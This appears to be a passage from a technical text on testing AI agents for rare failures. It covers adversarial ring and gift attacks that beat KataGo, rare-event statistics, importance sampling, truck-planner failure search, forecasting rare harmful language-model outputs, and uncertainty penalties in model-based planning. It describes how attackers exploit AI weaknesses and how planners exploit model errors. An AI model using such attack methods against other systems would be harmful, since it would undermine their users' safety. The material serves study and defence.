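Experts knew that the programs had trouble with rings. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, dates the discovery to around 2020 or 2021 and says the other programs he tested had the same weakness. But according to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could create such positions in game after game.

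### Why more search helped only partly

The attacker won less often as KataGo searched more, but this alone doesn't prove that search improved KataGo's judgement. The attacker predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse when KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues therefore tested individual positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and repeated the search with more visits. KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

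Search can correct the network's error because it simulates moves with the exact rules of Go. If the search follows a line of play as far as the capture, the ring disappears from the simulated board and can no longer cause a wrong evaluation. On the Wall task, by contrast, the planner's longer searches used the same faulty transition model, and its success rate fell.

The attacker partly overcame deeper search by setting traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with modest search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. If five moves are worth considering at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of sequences to search by 25.

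The researchers also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move. That is roughly 100 times as many as programs use in computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

### Adding the attacks to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings, though of a slightly different kind.

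Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences, training a new attacker against each. The table gives each attacker's total training compute as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Type of attack | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
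| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| New program with a transformer network | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The gift attack exploits a different fault. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back. Go's *superko* rule, which forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the attacker's lost groups comes back to life. KataGo's code applies the rule exactly, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. But KataGo's developer reports in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that switching between versions of the rule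 in these positions didn't change the network's predictions. He suspects that the network never learned to use the rule in this shape because superko almost never affects which move is best. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of rings.

Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games. The attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth attacker beat every version of KataGo, even at high visit counts. The researchers conclude that the three weaker attackers had got stuck during training. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker was poorly trained, even when the program is unsafe.

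The extra training also appears to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of games against the version from the ninth round.

For the last defence, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected this was why it misjudged rings. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but a ring attack beat it in 78% of games. The attacker's compute looks high in the table because the program was trained only briefly and most of the attacker's own training was against KataGo. The original attacker, which had never played the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. These results make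 the type of network an unlikely cause of the weakness, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

To judge how serious these mistakes are, Tseng and colleagues asked whether an amateur could have avoided the loss by taking over at the right moment. They found that an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and defending against any one known attack took little compute. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. The researchers think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, if someone finds a way to produce them with less compute. KataGo's developer explains in his comment that the collection would have to be large because rings can differ in size, in what they enclose, in the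 liberties of every nearby group and in many other ways, and each attacker settles on only one or two of many weak points.

The study appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, but the newest KataGo network it attacked dates from May 2024, so its win rates don't apply directly to the versions in use in 2025 and 2026. KataGo can now also run transformer networks, but the transformer experiment gives little reason to expect them to fix the fault. Testing a current version would require training a new attacker against it, because the hardened versions easily beat old attackers but still lost to new ones.

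### Faults that only an attacker would reach

The attacker, which trained on a million games for this purpose, gives away most of the board to build one peculiar shape. Nobody plays this way except to exploit a computer, so one could object that the attacker's 97% win rate is no evidence of how KataGo performs against ordinary opponents.

The objection is correct about frequency. In the formula for failure probability, an attacker raises the chance of the trigger to nearly 1. In normal play, if the comment's estimate is right, fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a ring that KataGo would misjudge. KataGo should lose far fewer games than that to this fault, because the opponent also has to surround the ring and KataGo has to miss every chance to save it. The 97% figure is also a poor estimate of how often KataGo would lose once a ring had appeared, because the attacker learned to build the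 rings that KataGo handles worst.

One reply is that an ordinary opponent may reach by chance any position that an attacker can reach. This shows only that the probability isn't zero. If a fault appeared only after ten particular moves, and an ordinary opponent had a 1% chance of playing each, it would appear once in 10²⁰ games, which in practice means never. But if one game in 1,000 contained a ring, there would be about ten such games a day on a server that hosted 10,000.

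The breadth of the trigger therefore matters, and the evidence suggests that this one is fairly broad. A person can produce the rings without copying exact moves, and the rings cause trouble for several separately trained programs. Wu, KataGo's developer, also knew of the weakness before this attack existed. The gift attack seems much narrower. According to Wu, similar shapes do occur in real games, but usually after a different order of moves that makes the superko rule irrelevant.

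Ordinary opponents can expose faults too. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page of the project's website, describes a game between the transformer program and the professional Ryan Li. Li's opening led to a complicated corner pattern that past programs were known to misplay, and the transformer program seems to have had the same weakness. KataGo's developers had already corrected this weakness by adding such positions to KataGo's training.

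A trigger can also become more common. Once the ring attack was public, other players learned it, and people online came up with new kinds of ring. A delivery robot rarely has an opponent who studies its mistakes, but its own planner can also make triggers more common, as the agent's planner did on the Wall task.

The attack therefore shows that a program far stronger than any human can have a serious fault that ordinary play seldom reveals. It can't measure how often that fault would make KataGo lose to ordinary opponents, because Wang and colleagues trained the attacker only to win. Some other attack methods also account for how likely each failure is in normal use.

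## How much testing a rare failure takes

The direct way to measure an agent's failure rate is to run it under normal conditions and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero. An agent that fails once in 50,000 trips will probably get through a test of 10,000 trips without a failure, just as an agent that never fails would.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If each episode independently ends in a serious failure with probability p, the chance of n episodes in a row without one is (1−p)ⁿ. To turn a clean record into a limit on p, statisticians find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

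$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n. If p were higher than this bound, more than 95% of such tests would include at least one failure. The true value may be far below 3/n, but a test with no failures can't show how far.

The delivery robot that drives into drained canal locks fails about once in 100,700 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 90.5% chance of missing the problem. After a test with no failures, the developer could claim only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. A million trips in service would bring about ten failures.

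To show that p is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure. This robot only just meets the target, so it would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in a test that long. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure probability of about 1 in 2.8 million. A test that allows one failure is a little easier to pass, but it takes about 474,000 episodes to support the same claim.

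The expected number of failures in service is the failure probability times the number of episodes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures at scale. The estimate also depends on whether only harmful answers count as failures, or missing refusals and gibberish do too. A robot's developer likewise has to decide before the test begins whether scrapes and near misses count.

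### Test-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a classic study from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
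|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/n bound to miles instead of episodes. The second row is much higher because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures observed. With x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

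A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive as many miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish the safety of these cars before they go on sale.

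Crashes are common enough to measure on the road. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a hidden error may cause very few crashes, most of them severe.

### When the bound doesn't hold

The 3/n bound assumes that the test trips are a random sample of the trips the robot will make in service. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 takes place in snow and the test included no snow. The test then gives no information about the snow trips, which could all fail. After 300,000 test trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in service is therefore 1/100,000 + 1/1,000, or about 1 in 990, and more testing without snow would hardly lower it.

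A software update restarts the count, because the old version made the failure-free trips. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day needs 30 days to complete 300,000. If its developer updates the software every two weeks, no version completes more than 140,000, and the best available bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 47,000 trips. The small size of an update is a weak reason to keep counting the old trips, since a small change in a planner's predicted scores can change which plan it chooses.

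The bound also assumes that failures are independent. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, explains that a machine-learned model's mistakes are usually not random, whereas engineers can treat the breaking of a physical part, such as a steel axle, as a random event. Every robot in a fleet runs the same software, so a flood that makes one robot fail will also make the others that encounter it fail.

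For example, suppose a flood covers part of the town on one day in 1,000, and 1% of that day's 10,000 trips end in the water, losing about 100 robots. The average failure probability is 1 in 100,000 per trip. If failures were independent, a 30-day test with 300,000 trips would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. With floods, the chance is 97%, because the test covers only 30 days of weather however many trips the robots make. After 30 days without a failure, the 3/n bound on the daily chance of a flood is still one in ten.

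To show that flood days are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 days without a flood, or more than eight years. Running the test in 100 towns with unrelated weather would reduce this to 30 days. Variety of conditions can therefore matter more than the number of trips.

### Learning where an agent fails

Most episodes in a random test are easy, so a developer could save time by running only those in which the agent is likely to fail. These are hard to identify when the agent has almost never failed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) identified them by learning from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent.

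The researchers used two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid with 21 joint controls starts in a pose drawn from a collection of about 60 million and fails if it falls. In the other, a car has to drive along a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. They trained five agents for each task.

The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes each, and after training the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, so a test as long as the training could end without one.

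During training, however, the agents had fallen much more often. The researchers used the last 200,000 training episodes to train a network that predicts the chance of failure. Its inputs are the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise it was adding to the agent's actions. To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

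| Task | Median episodes to a failure, random testing | Median episodes to a failure, with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The search picks the highest of 10,000 learned estimates, so it is open to the same selection effect as a planner. The effect does little harm here because the researchers run the agent to check each choice, and an overestimate wastes one episode. Drawing ten times as many poses even reduced the median search from 33 episodes to 11.

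Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting poses from which the agent had fallen during training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five agents, it never found any, although that agent could still fall. An agent can learn to handle every pose that made it fall in training and still fall from other poses.

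### Importance sampling

A search like this doesn't show how often an agent fails, because the tester has picked the dangerous cases. *Importance sampling* corrects for that choice. The tester runs risky episodes more often than they occur in use, and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

Let s(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n test episodes, the estimated failure probability is

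$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if episode t ended in a failure and 0 if it didn't. The average of this estimate over many tests is correct for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. But a poor q makes single estimates vary wildly. If f(x) is the chance of failure from x, the variance is lowest when q minimizes the sum of s(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starting conditions. The solution is

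$$q(x) \propto s(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

In the flood example, 1 trip in 1,000 takes place in a flood, and the robot fails on 1 in 100 of those. Suppose it fails on 1 in 100 million of its other trips. The square roots of the two failure rates are 0.1 and 0.0001. Multiplying each by its share of trips, 0.001 and 0.999 respectively, gives about 0.0001 in both cases, so half the test episodes should be flood trips.

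In a test of 10,000 episodes, 5,000 are then flood trips, and about 50 of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct failure rate, 1 in 100,000. A random test would need about five million trips to produce 50 failures.

Nearly all the failures happen on flood trips, but a test can include too many of them. If the tester chose episodes in direct proportion to s(x)f(x), 99.9% would be flood trips. An ordinary trip that failed would then have a weight of about 1,000, and a single one would raise the estimate to 1 in 10. Such a failure is very unlikely, but its effect is so large that the variance is exactly the same as in random testing. The square root keeps enough ordinary trips in the test to prevent this.

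Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used their predictor's estimate. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. Rejecting a condition takes almost no computation, because the agent never runs it.

They then counted how many episodes it took to estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence. On the humanoid task, importance sampling took 15,000 episodes and random testing 510,000. On the driving task, the figures were 750 and 11,000. To check the estimates, the researchers had to measure the true rates with 20 million random humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes, which is too many to run on a physical robot.

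A predictor that underrates a dangerous condition can make the estimate badly wrong. If it rated floods so safe that only one test episode in a million was a flood trip, 99% of 10,000-episode tests would include no flood trips. The tester would see no sign of a problem and miss nearly all the risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of language models, calls this *under-coverage* and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the test produces many failures of other kinds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of samples.

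Uesato and colleagues had some protection against under-coverage because a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor also gave higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. They suggest running a random test alongside the predictor-guided one, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Versions that random testing can't rank

A developer often has many versions of an agent and wants to release the safest. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training and tried to pick the one least likely to fall. By the end of the random test, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the test could not distinguish between them. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

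They also ran 160,000 random episodes for each version as a reference. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version was not the safest. Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, so a developer who watched only average reward could release an update that fails more often than the previous version. This is good evidence for restarting the count after an update.

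### Agents that plan

None of these agents planned. The method also depends on weaker versions of an agent failing in similar ways to the final one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough when the weaker versions fail differently.

Planners could easily violate that assumption. The obvious way to weaken a planner is to give it less search, but in the example of the drained lock, an agent with less search would cause fewer disasters than the full agent. A planner with an earlier transition model would probably fail more often, but perhaps in other situations, because the error about the lock may have appeared late in training.

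### A commercial truck planner

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied failure search to a commercial planner built for real trucks. The planner samples long paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and then refines it. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and noise distorts the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

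With random noise, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the 3/n bound, its failure probability in this scenario could still be as high as 1 in 670. The researchers then used two methods that learn to produce dangerous noise:

- *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent to add the noise. That agent earns more reward for likely noise, and pays a penalty if the run ends without a collision.
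- *Diffusion-based failure sampling* trains a generator of noise sequences. In each round, it keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the generator on them.

After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The diffusion method caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but its noise was much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the researchers judged that the truck could not have braked in time. They attributed the other five to the planner.

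Both methods choose the noise to cause collisions, so neither percentage is the probability that the truck fails in service. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes judging a failure search by three measures: the share of runs that fail, how closely the failures match the common ones in use, and how much of the full range of failures they cover. Adaptive stress testing did very well on the share of runs that fail but poorly on range, because it kept finding variations of one pattern. That pattern still caused a collision in all 200 further runs in which the other vehicle cut in five metres nearer or farther away, so it did not depend on one exact setup.

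These methods don't need weaker versions of the truck's planner, because they learn from how close each run came to a collision. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed. Measuring closeness helps when danger builds gradually, as it does between two vehicles, but it would help less with an error that gives almost no warning, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

### Extrapolating from near failures

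Developers can also forecast failures, without causing any, by measuring how close a system comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for language models, which may give a harmful answer to one request in many thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues argue in the paper that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others that are important.

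Their method gives each test request a score based on p, the probability that the model answers it in the harmful way. Even a request that the model refuses almost every time has some small p. The score is

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. In theory, for many kinds of data, log S falls roughly along a straight line at the highest scores. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests.

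On this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has p = 1.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 3.6%. Then −log p drops from about 4.5 to 3.3. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 1.8, so the forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 is p = 16%.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In all their experiments, they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same source.

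*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a revision of a paper first released in May 2026 as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, splits the error in such forecasts into three main parts. The first is noise from the small number of test scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second comes from any curve in what the method treats as a straight line, and it can push the forecast either way. The third appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test happened to lack, and it makes the forecast too low.

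The dangerous case for a planning agent's developer is a kind of input that the tests never included. A thousand ordinary delivery trips may give a smooth record of how close the robot came to pedestrians, and a line may fit the closest cases perfectly, but these results contain no information about drained locks. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores if the common ones carry little information about them.

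In a small example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts has a 94% chance of including at least one layout with traps, so the forecast from the test is usually too low.

The same bias appeared with real inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from a collection of user chats marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the biggest current systems.

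They propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. On the grid, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward. With a further statistical correction to the forecasts, their method cut it by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26.

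Training can improve the forecast while making the model less safe. In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained it without a safeguard against added risk, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block changes that would improve the forecast by raising the risk.

Their training also needs examples of the rare inputs. The agent on the grid trained on enough layouts to include the ones with traps. A developer with that many examples of drained locks would already know about the problem.

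### When the simulator shares the agent's error

Uesato and colleagues could treat the simulator's results as correct because their agents acted only in simulation. A delivery robot has to cope with a real canal, and its simulator is another model that may misrepresent it.

Suppose the simulator also treats the drained lock as paving. The robot drives across and delivers its parcel, and the test records a success. A million episodes without a failure would show that the failure probability *in the simulator* is below 3 in a million, while the real probability is still about 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling would produce the same wrong answer with fewer episodes. A predictor trained on these episodes has no examples of failure at the lock, so it directs the tests elsewhere.

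An agent and its simulator can share an error for several reasons. Developers may test the agent inside the same learned model it plans with, in which case every adversarial plan counts as a success. They may train both models on the same faulty data, like the position records that made held-out error look normal on the Wall task. Or they may get the physics right but leave drained locks out of the list of situations to simulate because nobody thought of them. Warner and colleagues, for instance, added noise only to the position of the nearest vehicle, so their search could not reveal what the truck does when its sensors miss a vehicle.

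A failure search may rely on a learned model of the world. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses one because testers rarely know how likely real conditions are. Its importance sampling is exact with respect to the learned model, but if that model never generates a drained lock, reweighting its samples won't produce one.

Simulators also produce failures that could not happen in reality. Developers are likely to notice these errors because they investigate failures. They have much less reason to investigate a simulated success, so errors that hide a real danger tend to last longer.

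Real trips can reveal failures that the simulator misses, but random trips do so slowly. The real failure probability is at most the failure probability in the simulator plus the probability of a real failure that the simulator shows as a success. To show with random trips that the probability of such a missed failure is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 clean real trips, as many as it would need without a simulator.

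Targeted checks can take far less testing. A developer who suspects that the simulator handles canals wrongly could send one expendable robot towards an empty basin and compare the result with the prediction. Developers can also compare the simulator with a second one, built by other people from other data. Wherever the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, which suggests where to look. This comparison won't reveal a danger that both teams overlooked.

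## Experiments with warnings and safeguards

Even a long test can miss a hidden error, so developers also try to limit the harm such errors cause. Some remedies change the model or the planner before deployment. Others steer the search away from doubtful plans, or stop or correct the agent while it acts.

### Retraining the model before deployment

One possible remedy for model exploitation is to run the plans that exploit the model in a simulator, record the actual outcomes, and retrain the model on them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tests this with DINO-WM and a planner that improves a single plan in small steps by following the gradient. The method is a form of DAgger, which Talvitie's guarantee covers under certain conditions, but it made no difference on two of the three tasks.

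The researchers also tried *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they look for the small change to the latent state and the action that most increases the model's error. They then train the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\left\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\;a+\delta_a)-z'\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the transition model, z and z′ are the latent states before and after action a, and the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have a maximum size. The table gives success rates when the agent replans while acting.

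| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After planner-driven retraining | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

On 50 PointMaze problems, the researchers compared each plan's predicted distance from the goal with the distance in the simulator. The gap grew as the gradient planner refined its plan. Adversarial training reduced the gap, but planner-driven retraining didn't. The researchers attribute the gap to the original model's predicted cost, which rises and falls erratically with small changes to the actions, so a planner that follows the slope gets stuck on plans whose results the model predicts poorly. Adversarial training made the predicted cost smoother, but the extra data from planner-driven retraining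 didn't.

CEM showed almost no gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans. They found many on Wall, however, so planning by sampling doesn't always protect an agent. Planner-driven data might help a CEM planner more than it helped this planner.

Adversarial training treats the recorded outcome as correct for the altered action too. This is reasonable where small changes have small effects, but at the edge of a canal it could teach the delivery robot's model that a few centimetres make no difference. Adversarial training also keeps any wrong labels in the data. Its altered examples stay close to recorded ones, so it wouldn't produce an example of a drained lock if the data contained none.

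### Restricting the planner

A developer can also leave the model as it is and make the planner rely on it less. Nan Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 that planning less far ahead can give better results when data are scarce. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) restates this result and extends it to other restrictions on the planner.

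Let h be the effective horizon of the real task and k the shorter one that the planner uses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the lost return simplifies to

$$(h-k)+2k^2e.$$

The first part is the cost of being short-sighted. The second is the cost of errors in the model, where e shrinks with the square root of the number of samples for each action in each state. (It also grows slowly with the number of policies that could be optimal, which the following figures ignore.)

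For h = 100 and e = 0.01, planning with the full horizon gives a bound of 200, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is lowest at k = 25, where it is 75 + 12.5 = 87.5. If the error is ten times smaller, e = 0.001, the full horizon gives the lowest bound, 20.

A guarantee that the loss is at most 87.5 out of 100 is still weak, but the experiments show the pattern more clearly. Arumugam and colleagues generated random environments with ten states, built models from 5 to 50 short recorded runs, and planned with various discount factors, which set the planning horizon. An intermediate horizon worked best, and the best horizon was longer when there was more data.

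They got almost the same curve by having the planner assume that some of its actions would be random. This lowers the scores of plans that work only if every move is exactly right, as many plans that exploit a narrow error do. They also limited the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. As the hidden layer grew to 2,000 units, the policy kept improving inside the learned model, but on the task itself it got worse beyond about 250 units.

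All three restrictions apply everywhere, including places where the model is accurate and a longer or more precise plan would be better. Arumugam and colleagues suggest restricting the planner less where the model is more reliable, but this requires knowing where the model is reliable. The bound does not provide that information either. Like the safe-horizon theorem, it favours short horizons for poor models, but it assumes n samples of every action in every state, and a hidden error may concern a state with no samples.

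None of the restrictions would reliably keep the delivery robot out of the drained lock. If the model predicts solid paving all around the route, random actions cause no harm in its predictions. A shorter horizon removes the reason to take the shortcut only if the time saved comes after the horizon ends, and it may also hide a danger that a longer plan would have revealed.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

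The planner could be bold where the model is reliable and cautious elsewhere if it had an estimate of the model's error for each step. Offline methods, which learn only from recorded data, depend heavily on such estimates because the agent can't correct the model by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every predicted step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

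where u is the estimated error of the transition model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 10 and a total u of 0.1, while an unusual one has a reward of 12 and a total u of 0.6. With λ = 5, the totals are 9.5 and 9, so the familiar route wins.

If u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, the penalized return never exceeds the true return. A policy with a high penalized return must then also have a high true return, so a plan can't score well after the penalty only because of a model error.

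However, the guarantee requires a very large λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the general version of the proof uses λ = γ/(1−γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. A model error of 0.01 then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. Developers therefore tune λ to get good results, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit instead. They divide state-action pairs into known pairs, for which they can guarantee that the model is accurate, and unknown pairs. In the model that the planner uses, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward. In practice, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a pair counts as unknown when the predictions of an ensemble of models differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that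 their softer penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

Caution costs most when the best policy would soon leave the known region. With plenty of data and a perfect search, the bound on MOReL's loss comes down to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where T is the step at which the best policy first enters the unknown region and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible loss is 73 points if T is always 100, but only 1.3 if T is 500.

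Pessimism still worked well on standard tests. MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Developers have since used penalties like MOPO's to train policies for real robots, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). But according to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recorded data include examples of it.

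### When an ensemble agrees on a mistake

MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the true error, and nobody can check this for states that are missing from the data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that developers instead use rules of thumb based on ensembles. Yu and colleagues use the spread of outcomes that the models predict, while many later versions use the disagreement between models.

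Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a good sign of missing data. The networks start from different random parameters, and training makes their predictions similar only where there are examples. Elsewhere, they tend to extrapolate differently.

It is no sign of an error that all the networks share. Write the error of model i as $b+e_i$, where b is the shared part and $e_i$ is that model's own random part, with mean 0 and variance σ². The average squared error of a model is then

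$$b^2+\sigma^2,$$

but the expected variance between the models is only σ². The shared part drops out because it moves every prediction by the same amount.

For example, suppose five models trained on data from dry months predict braking distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, but the robot needs 3 metres on wet cobbles. The predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.06 metres, and their average is 2 metres too short. A MOPO penalty based on this disagreement would be tiny, and MOReL would class the step as known.

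Models can share an error because they learned from the same wrong labels, because none of them receives a necessary input, or because they all use the same kind of network. If an empty basin looks just like paving in the camera image, adding more networks trained on those images will only produce more models that agree on the same wrong answer. Training each network on a different random sample of the recorded trips doesn't help either, since none of the recorded trips goes through the basin.

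### Disagreement that fades as errors grow

Disagreement can also fall over a long sequence of imagined steps while the prediction gets worse. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the type of latent model that Dreamer uses. The researchers trained five copies of the agent on each of four simulated tasks and added an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement about the next latent state.

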